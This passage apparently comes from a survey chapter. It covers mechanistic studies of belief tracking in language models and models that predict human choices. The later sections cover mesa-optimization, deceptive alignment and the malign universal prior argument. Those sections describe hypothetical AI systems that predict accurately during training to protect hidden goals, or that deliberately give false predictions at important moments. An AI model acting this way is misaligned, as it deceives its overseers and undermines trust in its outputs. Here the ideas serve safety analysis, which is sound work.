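Even perfect test scores wouldn't show whether a model applies a stored rule, keeps a record for each character, or reasons from the character's point of view, so researchers have also examined the models' internal mechanisms.

### Reading beliefs from a network

In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used linear probes on a language model's internal representations to decode what a character believed separately from what was true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues note in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) that changing these representations substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions. The network therefore encodes and uses information about belief, but these results don't show how it works out what a character believes or how it retrieves the answer.

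Li and colleagues tried to find which layers of a language model hold information about negotiators' beliefs, desires and intentions. They ran a model on a negotiation, copied its activations from one layer into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy about the negotiators' mental states. Activations from early layers generally produced the most accurate answers. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on beliefs in one dataset was about 22 percent using activations from the first layer and 7 percent using those from layer 24.

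Li and colleagues conclude that early layers encode most of this information. But activations from the first layers are still close to the original text, so the second copy could have computed the answers itself, as an overly powerful probe can. The experiment may therefore show where the text can be recovered rather than where the first model represents mental states.

### Looking back for an answer

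Prakash and colleagues worked out how Llama-3-70B answers questions about very short stories. In one, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and both containers are opaque. The right answer to a question about what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee", but for Bob it is "unknown".

The network first labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. Bob, the jar and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. At the word "coffee", the network stores the label for coffee with the labels for Carla and the cup. Linking the three items in this way is called binding.

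When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. An attention step uses these copies as a pointer, matching them to the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieving the label "second drink". Another attention step uses that label to find the word "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

They found the approximate layers for each stage by copying activations between stories and checking how the answer changed.

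| Information | Where it is | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels for characters and objects | At the words for the characters and objects | 20–34 |
| Character, object and drink labels bound together | At the word for the drink | 33–38 |
| Label for the right drink | At the last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The right drink itself | At the last token of the prompt | After 56 |

The most revealing swap used a second story with different drinks and the events in the opposite order. Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the jar with something else. The correct answer about Carla's cup is "coffee" in the original and "tea" in the new story. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from the new story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer",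 which is wrong in both stories.

The proposed mechanism predicts this odd answer. In the middle layers, the last token doesn't yet contain the word "tea", only the label "first drink", which refers to beer in the original story. If the network had already retrieved the word itself, the swap should have produced "tea".

Another swap tested the binding. The researchers reversed the order of the original story's two sentences, then copied the activations at each drink in the reversed version to the same drink in the original, which changed the drinks' order labels but not the words. Between layers 33 and 38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", because the labels for Carla and the cup now matched those stored at the wrong drink.

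### Adding what a character can see

The network uses another lookback when the story says Bob can observe Carla's actions. It creates a label for this relationship at the sentence that describes it, and later tokens use a copy of the label to retrieve information about Carla. Bob's belief about the cup then changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

To test this, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob can't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he can. Copying them at the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer when done between layers 10 and 23. Copying them at the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when activations were copied at both places. We would expect this if the two places hold matching labels that the network needs to connect. The researchers are less certain what information the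 network retrieves in this step, but it is probably Carla's order label.

These experiments test a proposed procedure as well as the information it uses. Prakash and colleagues also found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But in the main stories, each character handles a different object, so a character may lack knowledge but never holds a false belief. The researchers report that the mechanism also works on BigToM, another set of theory-of-mind stories.

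### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin and colleagues tested whether a network uses the same mechanisms for false beliefs as for other outdated information. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The answer to both questions is Elm Avenue, but only the first is about a belief.

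The third version uses Python code. If a program copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps its old value, but if the program only gives the list a second name, the change appears under both names. As in the stories, the right answer depends on whether a stored version still matches the current one.

The researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of prompts and replaced the output of one attention head at a time. When the prompts in a pair differed in whether the stored information was out of date but had the same correct answer, the most important heads were in layers 29 to 35. When the prompts differed only in the answer, the important heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The first group of heads apparently detects that the stored information differs from the current information, and the second retrieves the answer.

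The same heads tended to matter in all three tasks. With negative effects counted as zero, the effects of all 1,920 heads on divergence correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The researchers found a similar overlap between beliefs and photographs in a second model, Gemma-2-27B.

They then changed the outputs of 22 of Qwen's divergence heads, using directions taken from each task. On belief questions, a direction from the photograph task shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), compared with 20.9 for a direction from the belief task itself and 15.6 for one from code. These shifts are measured against random changes of the same size.

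Directions from the belief task worked less well on the other tasks. They had 68 percent of the effect of photograph directions on photograph questions and 36 percent of the effect of code directions on code questions. The tasks therefore share part of the mechanism, but the network may handle them somewhat differently.

Another experiment changed the signal in the residual stream just before most of the retrieval heads. The heads attended more to the other location, as expected if the signal directs their attention, but the model's final answer usually stayed the same. Adding the false-belief signal to stories in which Alice knew the truth switched the model's answer to the outdated location only 31 percent of the time. Removing it from false-belief stories switched the answer to the current location only 5 percent of the time. The signal influences the answer, but other parts of the network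 evidently contribute too.

In people, a brain region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have machinery dedicated to thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no equivalent in the two language models, but they caution that one might still exist. They used only three story templates and one code template, so the models might also rely on a fairly abstract pattern that all four share.

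### A shared slot for values

Two papers from July 2026 suggest that a network can store a believed fact and a real one in the same way. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for small sets of activation directions that controlled the model's answers when copied from one prompt to another.

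One set, which the researchers call the value slot, holds the colour. They found it by training it to control answers about a character's belief, but it was 87 to 95 percent as effective at controlling answers about reality, depending on the model. The slot apparently doesn't encode whether the colour is real or only believed.

A different set of directions, at the end of the question, selects which colour to report. The researchers call this the router. They took it from a prompt in which someone believes a different object is, say, green, and copied it into an open question about Anna's cup. The model's answer changed from red, the real colour, to blue, the colour Anna believes it is. It never changed to green, so the router carried an instruction to report the believed colour rather than a specific colour.

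There was a separate router for reality, and using either router in place of the other had at most 28 percent of the normal effect. The network also depends on these routers in normal operation, with nothing copied in. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

A linear probe still classified colour words with perfect accuracy by whether they came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. So the network encodes this distinction at the colour word, but the value slot there doesn't use it to separate the two.

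Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the reader must infer. For instance, if Anna sees Ben paint a cup blue but misses someone else repainting it red, the reader must infer that she thinks it is blue. In the base models (those without further training to follow instructions), directions trained on one kind of belief were 74 to 97 percent as effective on the other. But inferred beliefs depended on an extra step that used information about what the character saw. Changing which painter the character saw changed the inferred belief about 99 percent of the time, whereas information about visibility rarely affected a stated belief. This fits the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues found.

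The network may reuse the value slot for beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In one model, directions trained on ordinary beliefs had 90 percent of their usual effect on these nested ones. Qwen2.5-7B got only 9 percent of nested questions right before it was trained to follow instructions, and 94 percent afterwards. But the earlier version also got nearly all of them right when the prompt spelled out the two steps, so its low score didn't mean that it lacked the necessary representations.

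*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), by the same researchers, extended the idea to paintings, films, hypothetical situations and the past. A router trained on one of these contexts also controlled the others, with 71 to 89 percent of its usual effect, and the results for beliefs were not distinctive. But the paper's three models have only about three billion parameters, and all three failed the first paper's test of inferring a belief from what a character saw. The second paper's prompts state the belief outright, so its results provide little evidence about how a network infers one.

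### How belief heads develop

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used a team of AI agents to plan and run experiments on how such mechanisms develop. They studied Pythia-1B, a small language model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. One prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model then has to say either what James believes or what is true.

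Turning off one attention head in the fourth layer reduced the model's accuracy on the character's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Its accuracy on the truth was still 71 percent, and its general ability to predict text hardly changed. Turning off three heads in later layers instead reduced accuracy on the truth from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the character's belief to 100 percent.

During training, the model learned to report the character's belief before it learned to report the truth when that belief was false. As each ability developed, so did the effect of its own attention heads. Wang and colleagues interpret the two sets of heads as separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

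But the prompt states what James believes, so the model could answer the first question by copying the city that follows his name. Copying would be easy to learn early. It would also explain why accuracy rose to 100 percent when the researchers turned off the heads that help the model recall the real city. In Steele and colleagues' visibility test, the larger Pythia-2.8B repeated the most recent colour. The belief head in Pythia-1B may therefore help the model repeat claims rather than work out what someone knows.

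### Whether bookkeeping is enough

The larger models in these experiments can keep a character's information separate from the facts, update it according to what the character sees, and retrieve it when a question requires it. This is more than completing familiar phrases, and it reaches the third of the four levels, at least in short stories. But the parts that researchers have identified look like general bookkeeping and show no clear sign of re-enacting the character's thinking. The same divergence heads also help with a photograph, which has no thinking to re-enact.

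A defender of the models could reply that attributing a belief is just this kind of bookkeeping. To work out where Alice thinks the truck is, you need to know where she last saw it, whether it has moved, and whether she found out. Tracking these facts doesn't require a process that works only for minds. A belief and a photograph both represent a situation and can go out of date, so it makes sense for a network to handle them in similar ways.

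This is a good reply when the question is only what someone believes, but it is less convincing when the question is what they will do. Unlike a photograph, Alice can revise her belief if a friend tells her that the truck has moved, and she can weigh the longer drive against how much she wants tacos. Sahin and colleagues did ask where Alice would go, but the answer was just the place where she thought the truck was, so the network didn't have to compare her options.

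Davies distinguishes a theorist, whose internal states are about beliefs, from a simulator, whose internal states are about the world. A network that stores "blue" in the same value slot whether the cup is really blue or Anna only believes it is seems closer to the simulator. But it could store Anna's beliefs this way and still use a learned rule to predict what she does with them.

The mechanisms are also untested on more complicated stories. Sahin and colleagues haven't checked whether their divergence heads work when a character's belief changes several times, such as when someone sees an object move and is then told, falsely, that it has moved back. They haven't tested the heads on stories like the ones Sclar and colleagues' program found, either. Most of the experiments involve only two possible answers, which makes it hard to distinguish a true pointer from a simple preference for the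 older or newer value. The experiments also cover only answers the model gives immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers could look for simulation by giving Alice a choice that involves a tradeoff, such as between a truck she believes is nearby but expensive and one she believes is cheap but far away. They could then check whether the network also represents the truck she rejects, and whether its prediction switches to that truck when they edit her beliefs about the prices.

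## How much machinery it takes to predict human and animal choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists have recorded millions of choices by people and animals, mostly in simple tasks such as picking between two slot machines. Researchers have fitted predictors to these records that range from a network with a single unit to a language model with 70 billion parameters. Comparing them gives an idea of how much computation the predictions need.

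### A language model trained on experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each person's session is a text that gives the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. Training scored Centaur only on its predictions of the choices.

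The team kept a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log loss on their choices was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a set of 14 specialised models, most of them designed by psychologists for one kind of task. (These losses use natural logarithms, and multiplying them by 1.44 gives bits.) A predictor would have a loss of 0.44 if it gave every actual choice a probability of 64 percent, and 0.56 if it gave each one 57 percent. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

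Part of this margin may come from inferring each person's lasting traits. Each specialised model used the same parameters, such as the learning rate, for everyone. Centaur takes a person's earlier choices as input, so it can adjust to someone who learns unusually slowly.

Centaur also did well on some tasks it wasn't trained on. Its training data included people choosing between two slot machines, or more than three, but never exactly three. On an experiment with three, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the specialised model. When it played a two-machine game by itself, it scored about as well as people. But Musslick (2025) argues that the behaviour Centaur generates diverges from people's, even though it predicts their next choices well.

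In one experiment, a short formula predicted people as well as Centaur did. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. If x₁ to x₄ are a product's ratings, with 1 for good, 0 for bad and the most reliable expert first, its score is

σ · (x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 + x₄/8) + (1 − σ) · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

The first bracket favours the best expert's opinion, the second counts good ratings, and σ sets the balance between them for each person. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.25σ, so a person prefers A if σ is above 0.8. A second parameter sets how consistently the person picks the higher score. On a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers found the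 formula partly by looking at choices that Centaur predicted better than an earlier version of the formula did.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", and on two when they removed everything except the choices. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses. Xie and Zhu similarly report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur can beat specialised models without any description of the task, but does worse than them on some other tasks when it can't see earlier choices.

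The order to answer "J" is a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur has to predict what a person chose, and the record after the order shows that this person often pressed other keys. An ideal predictor would therefore ignore the order too. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

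The Centaur team did not respond to questions about these findings before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Before the critiques appeared, Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, but could serve as a benchmark for such theories. Binz and many of the same researchers later reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that Centaur's extra training improved its predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. That supports their claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't settle which parts of the prompt Centaur uses.

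Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, studied this more systematically with smaller models trained on the same data. They removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance remained:

R = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt),

where k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the loss from guessing.

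| What the prompt contained | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and layout, with placeholders for what the person saw and the outcomes | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

The models evidently use what participants saw and what happened after each choice. They can often do without the instructions, perhaps because the rest of the record reveals the task. The models had trained on full prompts and made confident mistakes when parts were missing, so the negative values don't prove that earlier choices contain no useful information. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better.

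A model can use the right information and still work quite differently from a person. A simulation in the strict sense should fail where people do, but in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment.

### When a few numbers are enough

Some tasks need very little memory. In reversal learning, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and at some point they swap without warning. An ideal player needs to remember only one number, the odds that a given option is currently the better one. As with the agent in the corridor, each result multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed amount, here 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The chance of a swap then pulls the odds back towards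 even.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice in this task and two variants. Networks with one to four units predicted as well as larger ones and outperformed more than 30 standard models. For the two monkeys in the reversal task, two units worked best. These small networks have little memory but a fairly flexible rule for updating it. Those with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the standard models.

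The networks also predicted the animals' choices better than a model of the ideal player did. After a missing reward, an ideal player shifts towards the other option, but one monkey moved towards having no preference. In the two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the alternative. A standard learning model with this drift added predicted almost as well as the network.

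In tasks like these, simulating the agent may take little more machinery than summarising its past. If a monkey decides by updating two values and usually choosing the higher one, a two-unit network that does the same is nearly running the monkey's own procedure. We can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether the network follows the same steps as the monkey, but the monkey may not do any long deliberation that the network could leave out.

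Networks needed more units to predict people. Those with 5 to 20 units predicted best in three human tasks with up to six possible actions. Each person had made only 150 to 200 choices, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone, then trained a small network for each person to match the large network's probabilities. The unit counts may understate how much people remember, because weak influences are hard to detect with so little data. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) cites evidence that single past events can have an outsized effect on later choices, which a few running averages would not capture.

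### Predicting habits with short programs

You can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE. A language model takes a short record of an agent's behaviour and writes many short Python programs that might explain it. Like the ideal predictor of an unknown agent, ROTE treats these programs as the possible kinds of agent, weights each by how well it fits the record, and averages the predictions of the most probable ones. ROTE gives the action a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the action the agent actually takes has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.02 under one that didn't. A single step on which two programs disagree can therefore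 shift the odds between them by a factor of 45.

In a grid where agents patrolled or moved coloured blocks according to ten hand-written scripts, ROTE predicted their actions more accurately than a system that infers goals and beliefs, a language model that predicts actions directly, and an imitation network similar to ToMnet. ROTE also did best when an agent moved to a new layout and ROTE had to reuse the programs it had already inferred.

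In another test, ten people acted out their own interpretations of the scripts. ROTE again beat the other systems, and predicted the actors' next actions about as accurately as 25 human volunteers did. It was better than the volunteers at predicting repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The volunteers were much better at predicting someone who was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

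This is good evidence that scripts can beat goal inference when behaviour is scripted, but the researchers had asked people to follow scripts. The goal-inference system also used fairly small language models, so a stronger version might do better. And a program can be more than a shallow heuristic. Some of the hand-written scripts searched for the shortest path to a block, and a predictor that inferred such a script and ran it would come close to simulating the agent in the strict sense.

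### Standing in for a particular person

Researchers also use language models in place of survey respondents or experimental volunteers, often by describing a person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions help to predict individuals, using a larger dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Adding details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses made almost no difference, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02. One possible reason is that a person's earlier choices in the experiment soon reveal more about them than their age does.

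Earlier studies had found that such descriptions can make a model's answers resemble those of a population, which is much easier than predicting each person's answers. If 60 percent of a group would say yes to a question, a model that says yes at random 60 percent of the time reproduces the group's split, but it matches the answer of a randomly chosen member only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time.

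People don't always give the same answer when asked again later, so a natural benchmark for a predictor is how often their two answers match. But a predictor can beat this benchmark without simulating any of the person's thinking. Suppose someone says yes to a question 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, but a predictor that always guesses yes will be right 80 percent of the time. So a predictor that matches someone's consistency hasn't necessarily reached the limit of how well they can be predicted.

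Better reasoning can make a model worse at predicting people. In the same study, models trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step predicted human responses less well than their base models, by an average of 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively. The gap was especially large in experiments on reasoning. The study suggests that base models capture human biases, which later training replaces with correct answers.

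### The noise floor

Even an ideal predictor of people's choices would have some loss, because the same person facing the same choice again would sometimes choose differently for no recorded reason. Researchers call this limit the noise floor, or the noise ceiling when they measure accuracy. They can estimate it by training flexible predictors and seeing where improvement stops.

Oh and Gobet's results suggest that models of familiar experiments are near the lowest possible loss. Eight models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had losses from 0.509 to 0.537, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the last. Even the smallest model matched a reproduction of Centaur more than a hundred times its size when given enough additional trainable parameters. But the training method could partly explain this limit, and the true minimum might be lower.

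Reaching the floor doesn't seem to require explicit search, even in a game that rewards planning. Oh and Gobet cite work by Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained networks on 82.8 million human moves in 4-in-a-row. The networks revealed systematic errors in a cognitive model that predicts players' moves by searching ahead. However, the networks may have learnt to do some look-ahead themselves.

Small models do much worse on unfamiliar experiments. On 18 of these, the losses of the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model not trained on human choices. Learnt habits are also less useful when a person pursues a goal over many steps, as ROTE's trouble with the pink blocks suggests, or when the choice depends on careful calculation, as it does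 for the strongest chess players.

The existing data can't show whether a model that has learnt how someone handles one kind of task could predict what the same person does in another. In both large datasets, each participant appears in only one experiment, so researchers can't test, for example, whether what a model infers from a person's choices between slot machines helps it predict how that person would plan a route.

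## Whether a predictor of goal-seeking agents becomes one

A system that predicts an agent's path through a maze by working out routes to the agent's goal already has much of what it would need to reach that goal itself. Some researchers therefore worry that training a system to predict agents could turn it into one. Whether this happens depends largely on where the goal comes from and whether the system keeps it when predicting a different agent.

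### Search that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If training finds a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to search for red things instead, and the difference would go unnoticed until the network met a blue door.

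The definition of an optimizer concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. A table of game moves isn't one either, however good the moves are.

Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to favour mesa-optimizers, and used a toy model to explain why. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the range of policies still in play. It faces N situations that each need a different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and training divides the rest among ready-made heuristics for each situation. The best x is the one that maximises

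(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 situations, training does best by building no search and giving each situation 100 bits of heuristics. With 100 situations, heuristics alone would provide only 10 bits each, while using all of P for search would provide 20 bits in every situation.

A preference for short programs has a similar effect, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. Penalising computation at run time should have the opposite effect. Training may also never produce a search algorithm if partial versions of it don't lower the loss.

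These are close to the conditions under which networks learnt general procedures instead of memorising, and the star-shaped graphs are a clear case where training failed to find such a procedure. Model size may be an exception. Hubinger and colleagues thought larger models were more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer because they can represent more algorithms, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. Both could be right if extra layers help a network search and extra width lets it store more memorised answers.

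Modelling an agent often requires no search. The predictor in the corridor only counted steps, and tracking what Sally has seen only requires keeping a record. Prediction favours a mesa-optimizer mainly when the predictor has to work out an agent's plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about optimization in this way could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also counts next-word prediction among the kinds of training that can produce a mesa-optimizer. But the machinery needs an objective, which it could get in at least three ways.

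### Borrowed goals, lasting goals and captured predictions

The maze predictor searches for routes to whichever goal the agent seems to have, so it may search for routes to B with one agent and to A with the next. It meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer while it searches, but its objective is an estimate of the agent's goal. It also predicts the agent's wrong turns, which a system trying to reach B itself would avoid. The grid predictor whose subgoals researchers could switch on is a similar case, if it searches at all.

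A predictor's own lasting goal would stay the same whichever agent it was watching. Log loss discourages such a goal. Suppose the predictor always gives steps towards A a probability of 0.9. At a fork between A and B, where the agent wants B and takes the path to B 90 percent of the time, the average loss is 3.0 bits, compared with 0.47 for a predictor that knows the agent's goal. A lasting goal could survive training if it rarely affected predictions during training. It could also survive if the predictor understood that it was in training and predicted accurately to protect its goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

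In a captured prediction, the goal belongs to the simulated agent. Suppose Anne uses a predictor to find out where Sally will hide the marble, and it simulates Sally in such detail that the simulated Sally realises what Anne is doing. The simulated Sally could choose the basket to send Anne to the wrong place, even though the real Sally, who doesn't know about the predictor, will choose the drawer.

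| | Evidence inside the network | Evidence in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed goal | The represented goal changes with the agent | They fit each agent's aims and mistakes |
| Lasting goal | One represented goal influences outputs in unrelated contexts | They favour the same outcome for different agents, perhaps only outside training |
| Captured prediction | The modelled agent represents the predictor's users, and its choice affects the output | They are accurate until a user relies on them for something the agent cares about |

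The behavioural evidence is weaker, because a lasting goal and a captured prediction can both produce ordinary, accurate outputs as long as accuracy serves the goal. Finding a search inside the network isn't enough to show that it pursues a goal either, since the network in the chess engine Leela sometimes finds a winning line and then plays a different move. The most informative test would be to change the goal represented in the network and check whether its outputs follow the new goal across many unrelated contexts.

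Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a system can predict agents accurately without having goals of its own. They propose training it only to explain a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its predictions never influence training. Ordinary pretraining on text comes close to this, but they think it still leads models to imitate human drives. Given a sentence such as "I must not let them switch me off", their system would therefore record who wrote it and when, and estimate the probability of claims about the world, rather than continue the text.

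Bengio and colleagues prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare among the candidates and training doesn't favour them. They assume this rarity, arguing that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They specify what the step that relabels the text must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

### Reasoners inside a universal predictor

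The best-known argument for captured predictions is Paul Christiano's, about an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program. Xu (2020) sets it out in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The predictor gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), discards programs that have made a mistake, and predicts the next bit from the weights of the rest. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. It ignores how long a program takes to run, so no real computer could use it.

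Suppose we use the universal prior to predict what someone will type. One program simulates our universe and reads off the typing, but it needs many bits to specify which keyboard to read. Another simulates a universe with simpler laws for so long that intelligent beings evolve there. These beings realise that people elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make decisions. They simulate our universe and broadcast correct predictions of the typing, so their program keeps its weight in the prior. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they broadcast a false one that serves their ends.

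Xu estimates that it might take only 16 bytes to describe the rules of such a universe, its starting pattern and a way of reading its output, using Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid. A realistic range might be 10 to 1,000 bytes, but Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to describe the circumstances of an important decision made with the universal prior.

The prediction depends on the two programs' relative lengths. If both have predicted everything correctly so far and one is 10 bits shorter, it has about 1,000 times the weight and almost completely determines the next prediction. The beings may save bits because they broadcast only data that matter to someone, while the honest program has to specify one keyboard out of everything in the universe. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the others saves about 10 bits. Xu guesses that the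 beings could save another 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on users whose version of the prior favours the beings' own universe. But nobody has calculated either program's length, and an error of 20 bits would change their relative weights by a factor of about a million.

### Objections to the malign prior

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the program contains the laws of a universe and the deviation follows from what the inhabitants decide, so the program doesn't need an instruction to deviate.

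It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would control the output. The program reads some part of their universe, but they can't tell which part from inside it. They could target the places that are simplest to specify, though a simple rule might start reading long before life evolves. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the honest program also has to specify where and when to start reading, so this difficulty doesn't count only against the inhabitants. That is a fair point about program length in bits, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants could identify the right place.

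The inhabitants would also need a reason to simulate other universes. The universal prior does not penalise running time, but the simulations would take up computation that the inhabitants could use for other things. Civilisations with opposing aims might also cancel out one another's influence, unless one very simple universe has most of the prior's weight.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to accept that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. For the prior to be malign, the other universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment also takes bits. Its inhabitants must also care a lot about influencing universes they can never visit. Their program loses weight each time they leave an important decision alone. If it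 assigns a 10 percent chance of interference to each decision, then after 50 decisions without interference it has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, of its original weight relative to the honest program. Inhabitants who wait for one particular decision avoid most of this loss, but can influence only that decision.

Limiting computation removes the programs that simulate whole universes, but programs with goals may still influence the predictions. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter notes that if every program has limited length and running time, the predictor's total extra loss, compared with any efficient program in the set, is at most about that program's length in bits. Another replies that a program with goals could stay within this limit by choosing carefully when to be wrong. If the efficient program is 1,000 bits long, the limit allows about 150 predictions that give the truth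 a probability of 1 percent instead of 99 percent, and a few such errors at the right times might be enough to serve the program's goals.

Researchers also disagree about whether a preference for fast programs would help prevent deception. Hubinger has argued that even the smallest circuit that performs a set of tasks could contain a deceptive optimizer, if search is the most efficient way to perform them. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* questions his proof and argues that favouring programs that are both fast and simple generally works against deception.

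Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes his argument without the universal prior. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent predictor whether their president will later approve of going to war. The predictor reasons that simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, and that the simulators will make the president approve of whichever choice suits their own interests. It therefore predicts what the simulators would show it. Matolcsi concedes that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

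Today's language models are much further from meeting these conditions. Their layers perform a fixed number of steps per token, so they can't simulate a universe until life evolves, and training gradually adjusts one network instead of weighing every program. The argument shows that accurate past predictions don't guarantee accurate future ones, but it gives little reason to expect agents to take control of an ordinary language model's predictions.

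### Least squares inside a transformer

Some researchers use the term mesa-optimization for something much more modest. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict sequences of numbers from simple simulated systems. They argue that the networks learn a small temporary model of each sequence as they read it, by gradient descent on

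L(Φ) = Σ ½ (next item − Φ · current item)²,

where Φ is the temporary model's coefficient, or a matrix of coefficients if each item is a list of numbers.

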